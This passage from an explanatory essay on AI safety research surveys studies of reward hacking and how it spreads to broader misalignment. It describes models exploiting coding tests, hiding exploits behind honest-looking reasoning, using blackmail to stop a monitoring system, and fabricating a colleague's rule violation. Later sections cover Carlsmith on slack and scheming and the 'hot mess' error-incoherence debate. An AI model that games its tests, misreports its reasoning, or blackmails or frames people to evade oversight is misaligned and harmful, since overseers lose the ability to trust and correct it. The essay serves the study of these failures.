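This is positive if the parameter changes that make exploits more likely also make blackmail more likely. ∇B can't be worked out from the scoring rule, because it depends on how earlier training set the network's parameters. Adding permission to the prompt doesn't change the scoring rule, but it can change which parameter changes raise J, and therefore how much the two directions overlap.

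Training may even favour general misbehaviour over the narrow kind shown in the training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) summarizes research which found that a model can learn the narrow kind alone, but that general misbehaviour fits the data better for the same size of parameter change.

Jose and Stastny confirmed the effect of permission. They told Llama during training that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to exploit the tests, but its misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to exploit them.

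They then tried to give the model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented exploits as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed convinced, since it defended reward hacking in debates and rated its own exploits more favourably. Yet after reinforcement learning without the permission prompt, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. All four runs with the documents scored higher on misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than all five without them (0.25 to 0.36). If the documents made no difference, the chance of that split would be one in 126.

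This counts against the idea that the model's stated opinion of cheating controls how far the harmful behaviour spreads. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked reward hacking with misalignment, and that the documents changed what the model said without breaking that link. The documents may even have strengthened it. Another difference is that permission in the prompt makes using an exploit close to following instructions, which a document the model was trained on weeks earlier can't do.

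However, training on documents could create a new link between reward hacking and another behaviour. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as preferring consequentialist answers to ethical questions, which judge acts by their results. Neither these documents nor reinforcement learning had much effect alone, but a model trained with both gave markedly more consequentialist answers, although the coding reward had nothing to do with ethics.

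### Replication with open models

When Golechha and colleagues repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models, exploits appeared fairly reliably but misalignment did not. Most of the misalignment that did appear was in two tests. In Monitor Disruption, the model learns of a plan to install a system that could detect its misalignment, and it is given information it could use for blackmail to stop the plan. In Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant whose programme will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate a violation.

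The table shows how often models gave misaligned responses after learning the exploits. The first three rows show some of the most misaligned runs in which the prompt described the exploits. The last two rows give both runs of each model trained on documents.

| Model | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1% | 18% |
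| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 2.5%, 3.5% | 5.5%, 7.5% | 4%, 10% | 65%, 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 2.1%, 2.7% | 1.5%, 1.5% | 9%, 15% | 25%, 15% |

For a baseline, Golechha and colleagues ran the same training with the exploits disabled. Most models trained with the prompt behaved worse than this baseline on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague, though GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed. Among the models trained with documents, overall misalignment clearly increased for Olmo 32B, but the increase was less clear for Olmo 7B because its baseline had also drifted towards misalignment. Unlike Anthropic, they found that the documents alone raised the overall misalignment score of two of their four models.

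The rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Golechha and colleagues used a stricter grader, because the original graders had counted garbled or confused answers from small models as misaligned.

They also trained Olmo 32B with and without a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its starting point, and it learned the exploits either way. With the penalty, the model's written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem while its code contained an exploit, and the model showed less misalignment elsewhere. In a June 2026 follow-up, UK AISI found the same mismatch between reasoning and code in three repetitions. Models whose reasoning described the exploit had about three times the misalignment rate of models with the mismatch.

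The penalty that holds the model close to its starting point seems to limit the spread of misalignment mainly by removing talk of cheating from the reasoning, rather than by leaving the model less room to change in other ways. When the institute kept the penalty but deducted a small amount of reward if the reasoning didn't match the code, the model went back to describing its exploits, and its misalignment was significantly higher again. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weakened because a model that doesn't write down its intentions may also be harder to catch in the misalignment tests.

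Telling the model it could cheat had no clear benefit in their replication. They compared six prompts on Olmo 7B, with one run each, and the prompts that allowed exploits produced the highest rates of misaligned behaviour on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague. All six runs included the KL penalty, so there may have been too little misalignment for a benefit to show.

Anthropic's study and this replication show that learning to exploit coding tests can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations, and that the effect isn't limited to Claude or to one company's training methods. The baselines with exploits disabled make it unlikely that reinforcement learning on code alone causes the effect. But the size of the effect varies so much between models, tests and repetitions that a developer couldn't apply one study's rate to another system.

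### Exploits without wider misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov found that reward hacking almost never spread to other harmful behaviour. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding environments and let the models discover the exploits themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before using one. Both models' misalignment scores on Anthropic's six tests were close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, as it had before training.

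Yudelson and Ivanov even tried to cause misalignment by adding a warning that exploits were a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. The exploit rate fell briefly and then recovered, the models never mentioned the warning, and the misalignment scores didn't change. Both models do become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that reinforcement learning taught the models a set of tricks rather than a new character. Perhaps describing the exploits beforehand, as the other studies did, leads a model to treat them as a single trait with a bad reputation.

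A commenter on their post claimed that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning had failed and gone unpublished. If so, it happens less often than the published studies suggest.

A third pattern appeared in an Anthropic study from August 2026, which Astral Codex Ten discusses. The company trained a version of Claude, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", on the worst training environments it could find. The model cheated on many kinds of graded task but otherwise behaved no worse than the regular Opus. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Its misbehaviour had spread to whatever looked like a graded task. This fits the growing attention to graders in o3 better than it fits a general turn to evil.

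### What an analysis of the reward would have missed

If a developer had worked out every optimal policy for Anthropic's coding reward before training began, they would have found ways of passing the tests, including the three exploits. They would have found no reason to expect sabotage or lies about goals, because neither earns reward. The developer could instead have listed every behaviour compatible with a perfect coding score, but this upper bound would include anything the model might do outside coding.

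By the end of training, Jose and Stastny's models used exploits in nearly 100% of attempts, with or without the documents, so they were presumably getting almost all the available reward. Their misalignment still differed considerably, and distance from the optimum doesn't explain the difference either.

A defender of the incentive view can reply that this analysis defines incentives too narrowly. Training acts on a network that already associates cheating with other things, and someone who knew those associations could have predicted the spread. The consequentialism experiment supports this, because Jose and Stastny planted an association and reinforcement learning then brought out the trait they had chosen.

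In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report smaller effects in the same direction. They trained a Claude Haiku model on documents about a fictional Claude that often exploits its rewards. The documents contained no demonstrations, yet the model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Training on documents about a Claude that never exploits its rewards lowered the rate to 2.9%. More realistic training afterwards removed most of the worst effects.

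Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, show that the same reward can have different by-products in models with different earlier training. They rewarded GPT-OSS 20B, and versions of it that they had first trained to follow a written set of rules, for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. All of them learned to answer. In the versions trained on rules, 92% of harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is only a small weapon, compared with 34% in the model without that earlier training.

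The broader account explains a good deal, but it has a mixed record of predicting results. Jose and Stastny had good reason to expect their first set of documents to reduce misalignment, but misalignment increased. Yudelson and Ivanov expected a stern warning to increase it, with equally good reason, and the warning had no effect. Until researchers can measure the relevant associations before training, the unpredictability view is the better guide to how far misbehaviour will spread, even when the exploit itself is easy to predict from the reward.

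Golechha and colleagues suspect that open models associate reward hacking with immorality less strongly than Claude does, which would explain the weaker results they found. Researchers could test this by measuring the association in a range of models and ranking them by expected misalignment before training them all on the same exploitable tasks. A correct ranking would show that the spread of misbehaviour can be predicted in advance, as SimHack showed for the onset of exploits.

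## Whether suboptimal systems are safer or only less predictable

Developers who can't predict what a model will learn from training might still hope that light training will keep it harmless. Carlsmith examines this hope using the idea of slack, the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. He compares training with little slack to a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits fall behind, and training with a lot of slack to a firm whose staff can spend most of the day on their own projects if they occasionally make some money. He admits that he can't make the idea much more precise and that it may prove misleading.

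Slack is relative to what a model can do. A weak model may fall far short of the optimum with no slack, because it can't do better. Slack matters when a model could earn more reward than it does and training does not close the gap.

Suppose that training can produce any of the delivery robot's three policies, as long as it delivers some minimum number of parcels per shift:

| Minimum parcels per shift | Policies that could result | Collisions per shift |
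|---|---|---|
| 38 | Fast and careful | 1 |
| 30 | Fast and careful, or reckless | 1 or 6 |
| 20 | Fast and careful, reckless, or slow | 1, 6 or 0 |

Lowering the minimum allows the most dangerous policy first and the safest one only much later. In this example, slack makes the outcome less certain but not reliably safer. Carlsmith leans towards less slack because it would give developers more confidence about what sort of model they will get.

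*Scheming AIs* (2023) is a report on whether advanced models might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model would have to spend some of its reasoning on its plans, which might slightly reduce its reward. If training leaves little slack, even a small reduction could make such a model a much less likely result.

However, reducing slack doesn't help separate goals that earn the same reward in training, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. Developers have to add new situations to tell such goals apart. For a model that has only seen gold as coins, Carlsmith suggests a situation where gold cupcakes are easier to reach.

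### Human evolution as a comparison

Turner compared training to natural selection, which didn't make passing on genes people's main goal. Carlsmith thinks selection has left humans quite a lot of slack so far, but that if it continued much longer, it might produce creatures that pursue genetic fitness far more actively.

Carlsmith says something similar about pleasure. Some people compare the brain's dopamine system to the reward in reinforcement learning, and point out that many humans would refuse to enter a machine that gave them endless pleasant experiences. Carlsmith leaves open whether the comparison is a good one. If it is, these refusals may only show that the dopamine system doesn't push people very hard, since many could get more pleasure by aiming for it directly.

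Humans are evidence that a long process of selection can leave room for goals other than having descendants, but not that an outside observer would want those goals or could have predicted them. For example, someone who knew only that selection favours descendants would have had a hard time predicting that some people would join monasteries and choose not to have children.

Carlsmith suspects that pretraining currently leaves less slack than reinforcement learning does. He also thinks developers may be able to reduce slack by training for longer and on more data. If the reward is flawed, less slack could make a bad result more certain. In Countdown-Code, for example, training with no slack would have ruled out every model that failed some puzzles and didn't rewrite the test.

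### The case for staying close to the starting model

The best argument that suboptimal systems are safer is that reinforcement learning starts from a language model with existing habits, which may be mostly benign, rather than from a random network. Light training would then leave the model near those habits instead of at an arbitrary policy among all those that earn enough reward. Six of the eight models in Countdown-Code roughly fit this pattern, since they got better at the puzzles and hardly ever touched the test.

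The argument is exact for best-of-*n*, which can't make any answer more than *n* times as likely as it was under the starting model. If that model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a million attempts, best-of-147 will give it at most about once in 6,800, and best-of-22,000 at most about once in 45. This limit holds for any proxy, however flawed, and for harms that nobody has thought of. Here weaker optimization gives developers more certainty, which is the opposite of what Carlsmith expects from slack.

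How much protection the limit gives depends on the starting model. If that model gives the dangerous answer in 1% of attempts and the proxy scores it highest, best-of-147 will give it about 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty offers a looser guarantee, because the penalty restrains the average change rather than the change in each answer's probability.

Carlsmith replies to a slightly different version of the argument, from people who accept that training will reward the wrong thing to some extent, for instance when human raters prefer a misleading answer, but hope that the model will learn to behave well anyway. He asks why a model that departs from the rewarded behaviour should learn good behaviour in particular. He grants that a policy like "just be honest" might be simpler or more natural than the alternatives, and that some people seem to settle on it even though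 honesty doesn't always pay. But he is wary of "wishful thinking", because people with this hope are treating greater uncertainty about a model's goals as a reason to expect the goals they want.

Pretrained habits give a specific answer to his question, but it needs checking for each model. In Countdown-Code, fewer than 200 bad examples among more than 15,000 were enough to change which models took up the exploit. Developers who rely on slack would have to know how often their starting model does the things they fear. That is hard to measure, and EleutherAI's initial estimates of how often rare exploits occur were wrong by a factor of several hundred or more.

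### Three kinds of unpredictability

Carlsmith is concerned about which model training will produce. People also call a model unpredictable if it acts differently each time, or if nobody has yet seen how it behaves in some situation. The delivery robot's owner would need a different test for each problem:

| Source of unpredictability | Example | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between attempts | A robot brakes at the same blind corner nine times in ten | Send it round the corner many times |
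| Variation between training runs | Two robots go through the same training, and one always brakes while the other never does | Train several robots |
| The owner's ignorance | A robot always brakes on dry roads and never in the rain, but the owner has only watched it on dry roads | Try new conditions |

A system can be unpredictable in one of these ways and regular in the others. An agent that runs past the coin in every new CoinRun level behaves the same way on every attempt, but it would surprise anyone who had only watched it in training. Exploits can become dominant at very different training steps in two runs of the same recipe, after which both models may use them on nearly every problem.

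*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) cites research in which models trained from different random seeds had identical accuracy but could disagree on 70% of individual predictions. The paper's own experiments with language models examine variation between attempts by a single model, which is the easiest kind to measure.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

The project grew out of a 2023 hypothesis by one of its authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called this the hot mess theory. To test it, he had four people list 60 AI models, animals, well-known humans and institutions. Five raters then ranked them by intelligence, and six different raters ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, AI models and organizations alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

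These rankings are the opinions of a small group. The instructions also combined pursuing a single fixed goal with not undermining oneself, but someone with a dozen interests may pursue each effectively without having a single goal.

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with repeated attempts at the same question. They split a model's average error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

The bias term is the error of the model's average answer, and the variance is the spread of its individual answers around that average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and it approaches 1 if almost all of the error comes from inconsistency.

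One version of the calculation uses the Brier score, which gives a wrong choice on a multiple-choice question an error of 2 and a right choice an error of 0. Here is how four invented models would do on a question whose correct answer is A:

| Model | Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
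| Torn | A 40%, B 60% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Scattered | A 40%, and B, C and D 20% each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Reliable | A 90%, B 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The stubborn model is the furthest from the optimum and the easiest to predict. The reliable model is the closest, yet it has the highest error incoherence, because this measure describes only the errors a model still makes. A model with high error incoherence is therefore not necessarily far from optimal, or even erratic in general.

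### Longer reasoning and larger models

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Newer models may behave differently. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, 500 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the examples in the prompt, so the variance on those questions reflects sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

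Errors were more incoherent on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. This was true for all the leading models and every type of task. On software problems, errors became more incoherent as the number of actions grew.

Error incoherence varied less regularly with model size. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but incoherence didn't rise with size in Meta's Llama 3 models on hard general-knowledge questions. Overall, reasoning length predicted error incoherence much better than model size did.

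Some of the fall in error incoherence on easy questions could come from mistakes in the benchmark. Hägele and colleagues assume that every answer key is right. If a key is wrong, a good model will give the true answer each time, which is counted as a consistent error. As models make fewer real mistakes, faulty questions would account for a growing share of the measured errors, and error incoherence would fall even if the models had become no more consistent.

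Averaging o4-mini's answers over several attempts reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, as theory predicts, but left the bias unchanged. So although the invented torn and scattered models are both right 40% of the time, a vote over many attempts would make the scattered model almost always right and the torn one almost always wrong.

### Learning the target before learning to reach it

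Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of size in a more controlled setting by training small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was a smooth four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others. The program took small downhill steps of fixed length, and the researchers recorded 20,000 of its paths. The networks, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict the next step from the current position.

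In the test, each network started at 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps by following its own predictions. The bias measures how far the average end point was from the bottom, and the variance measures how widely the end points were scattered. Both fell as the networks got larger, but the bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

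If that were true of AI systems in general, it would be reassuring in one respect, because an imperfect but capable system would mostly pursue the right goal and sometimes fail, rather than skilfully pursue the wrong one.

The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion, partly because its variance comes from differences between starting points, not between repeated attempts from the same one. Each network always chose its most probable prediction, so it would follow the same path every time it began from a given starting point.

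This also means a consistent mistake can count as variance. Suppose the bottom is at 0 on a line, and a network starts once at −10 and once at 10. If it always stops after four fifths of the distance, it ends at −2 and 2. The average end point is 0, so the bias is zero and the entire error counts as variance, even though the network made the same mistake both times. If the starting points surround the bottom evenly, even a network that never moved would have almost no bias. The larger networks did get closer to the bottom, but low bias alone doesn't show that they had learned where it was.

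One critic also objected to the comparison with misaligned goals. The small networks missed the bottom because they couldn't follow the path, not because they tended to go somewhere else. They also learned by copying correct steps, whereas a reinforcement learner has to find its own way to a reward.

### Disagreement over the word "incoherent"

Critics complained that the study doesn't measure incoherence in the ordinary sense, in which an incoherent agent has no stable goals or keeps undermining itself. By the study's measure, a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent. One critic also imagined a model so good that its variance is 0.001 and its bias term is 0.000001. Its error incoherence would be 99.9%, but that would be little reassurance if the model could outperform humans at whatever it pursued.

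One author accepted the point about the broken program but thought the near-perfect model would be good news, because when it pursued something it hadn't been trained to pursue, its behaviour would be inconsistent across copies and over time. The author made an exception for a model that developers had directly trained towards a harmful goal.

The team conceded that its terminology had caused confusion and that it had overstated some of the implications for alignment. An earlier abstract uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The team also acknowledged that it hadn't studied whether the mistakes within a single attempt fit together. This gap is important because a model could spend an hour on a well-organized harmful plan in one attempt and behave perfectly in the next, and its errors would still count as incoherent.

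Another participant defended the link to dangerous goals, arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, because it can achieve that goal and usually has no reason to act at random. Scattered errors in capable models would then be some evidence against this kind of failure. The critic replied that a deceptive system might look friendly and erratic while anyone was measuring it. The author answered that deception would show up as bias, because the system would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome. That is right if the tests include cases where the system acts on its real goal. But a deceptive model that answered science questions as well as it could would make only ordinary mistakes on them.

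The critic and the author also disagreed about how to summarize the results on model size. The critic thought the original abstract overemphasized the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, since measured incoherence stayed the same or fell in most experiments. The author replied that the summary depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that incoherence clearly rose in two of the three main settings. But those two are the survey of opinions and the imitation of an optimizer. The evidence from language models is mixed, and the revised blog post describes the relationship as inconsistent.

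### Does long reasoning cause erratic errors?

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain why errors are more incoherent after longer reasoning. One reader thought the finding was trivial, because models obviously make more mistakes on harder tasks.

On the software problems, more frequent failure does not by itself raise error incoherence. Each unit test either passes or fails. If a model's code passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a test that an earlier attempt had failed. If harder tasks lowered the pass rate on every test from 90% to 50%, error incoherence would also fall from 90% to 50%. For it to rise on longer tasks, a larger share of failures must come from tests the model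 sometimes passes rather than tests it never passes.

To separate reasoning length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error incoherence, although the two halves were similarly accurate.

A second critic thought this comparison still didn't settle the matter. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can make almost any answer look plausible. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers from any model, because of the nature of the questions.

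Uncertainty may also cause both long reasoning and incoherence. A model that starts down a confusing path may think for longer and also be more likely to end with an unusual answer. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This fits the explanation, since incoherence would be expected to rise if long reasoning were its main cause. They suggest that a larger budget gives models more chance to notice and correct mistakes. They counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" while reasoning, as a possible sign of self-correction, but found no clear pattern.

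The essay *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes three ways a model can fail. It might lose track of an important fact during a long task, never look for the fact, or take everything into account and still choose badly. The essay proposes testing for the first by rerunning a failed attempt with the fact repeated just before the harmful decision. If the model then chose correctly, it had probably lost track of the fact. The essay predicts that most errors in long attempts are of this kind, but no one has yet reported the experiment.

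Hägele and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect erratic behaviour. Few of the ways a complex system could behave amount to pursuing one fixed goal, so it is hard to train a system that does so, and small errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them. The critic replied that the same is true of writing grammatical English, which language models do very well, and that AI companies are working hard to make models better at long tasks. One author agreed that nearly every useful property takes work to produce, but said that companies train models to make fewer errors, not to make the remaining errors more or less consistent.

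### Consistent errors from flawed rewards

The study barely covers cases in which training rewards the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model's average behaviour departs from the training objective and how far that objective departs from what the designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, since a correct answer or a passing test was close to what anyone would want.

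In the experiments on exploits, the main problem was the gap between the objective and the designers' intentions. Phi-4-mini eventually used an exploit on 99.9% of test problems, a highly consistent error. Hägele and colleagues expect this gap, which is one part of the bias, to dominate when a powerful model has a poorly specified objective, because the variance and the other part of the bias would shrink as the model improved. They therefore conclude that research on reward hacking matters relatively more if models are unlikely to develop stable goals that nobody trained into them.

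A developer with a flawed reward has little reason to rely on erratic behaviour for protection. A half-trained model may use an exploit only some of the time, but if the exploit keeps earning more reward than the alternatives, further training tends to make the model use it more consistently.

### When erratic behaviour makes harm more or less likely

Inconsistency helps most when harm requires many steps. Suppose a sabotage plan has ten steps and a model takes each harmful step with an independent probability of one half. It completes the plan in about one attempt in 1,000, while a model that consistently pursues the plan completes it every time. The erratic model would also leave many unfinished attempts for people to notice.

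If a single action can do serious damage, inconsistency can be worse than a steady fault. Hägele and colleagues compare future AI failures to industrial accidents, and imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. Averaging several attempts can't help much in such cases, because the actions are irreversible.

Rare accidents are also hard to find in testing. For example, two coding agents could each cause an average of $10 of damage per task. The steady agent leaves the same small fault every time, while the erratic agent usually causes no damage but, at random, deletes data worth $100,000 in one task out of 10,000.

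| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage per task | $10 | $10 |
| Chance that 1,000 test tasks reveal no damage | 0% | 90% |
| Expected damage in a million tasks after release | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of seeing a known fault again in 100 repeats of the same task | 100% | 1% |

The developer would find the steady agent's fault in the first test and could repair it before release. The erratic agent would probably pass all 1,000 tests and then cause about 100 disasters in its first million tasks. The developer would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster before release. Even after seeing one, the developer would struggle to investigate the cause or confirm a repair, because the same task would almost always go well when run again.

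A fault that appears every time in one rare situation can be just as hard to find. If that situation also makes up one task in 10,000, the developer's 1,000 tests will miss the fault just as often. But once someone finds it, the developer can reproduce it at will.

For random accidents, checking each action before it takes effect is more promising than testing in advance. If a second model reviewed every deletion and missed 1% of the bad ones, the expected number of disasters in a million tasks would fall from 100 to one. However, Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that larger models tend to make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. If the reviewer missed half of the bad deletions because it made the same errors as the agent, the expected number of disasters would be 50.
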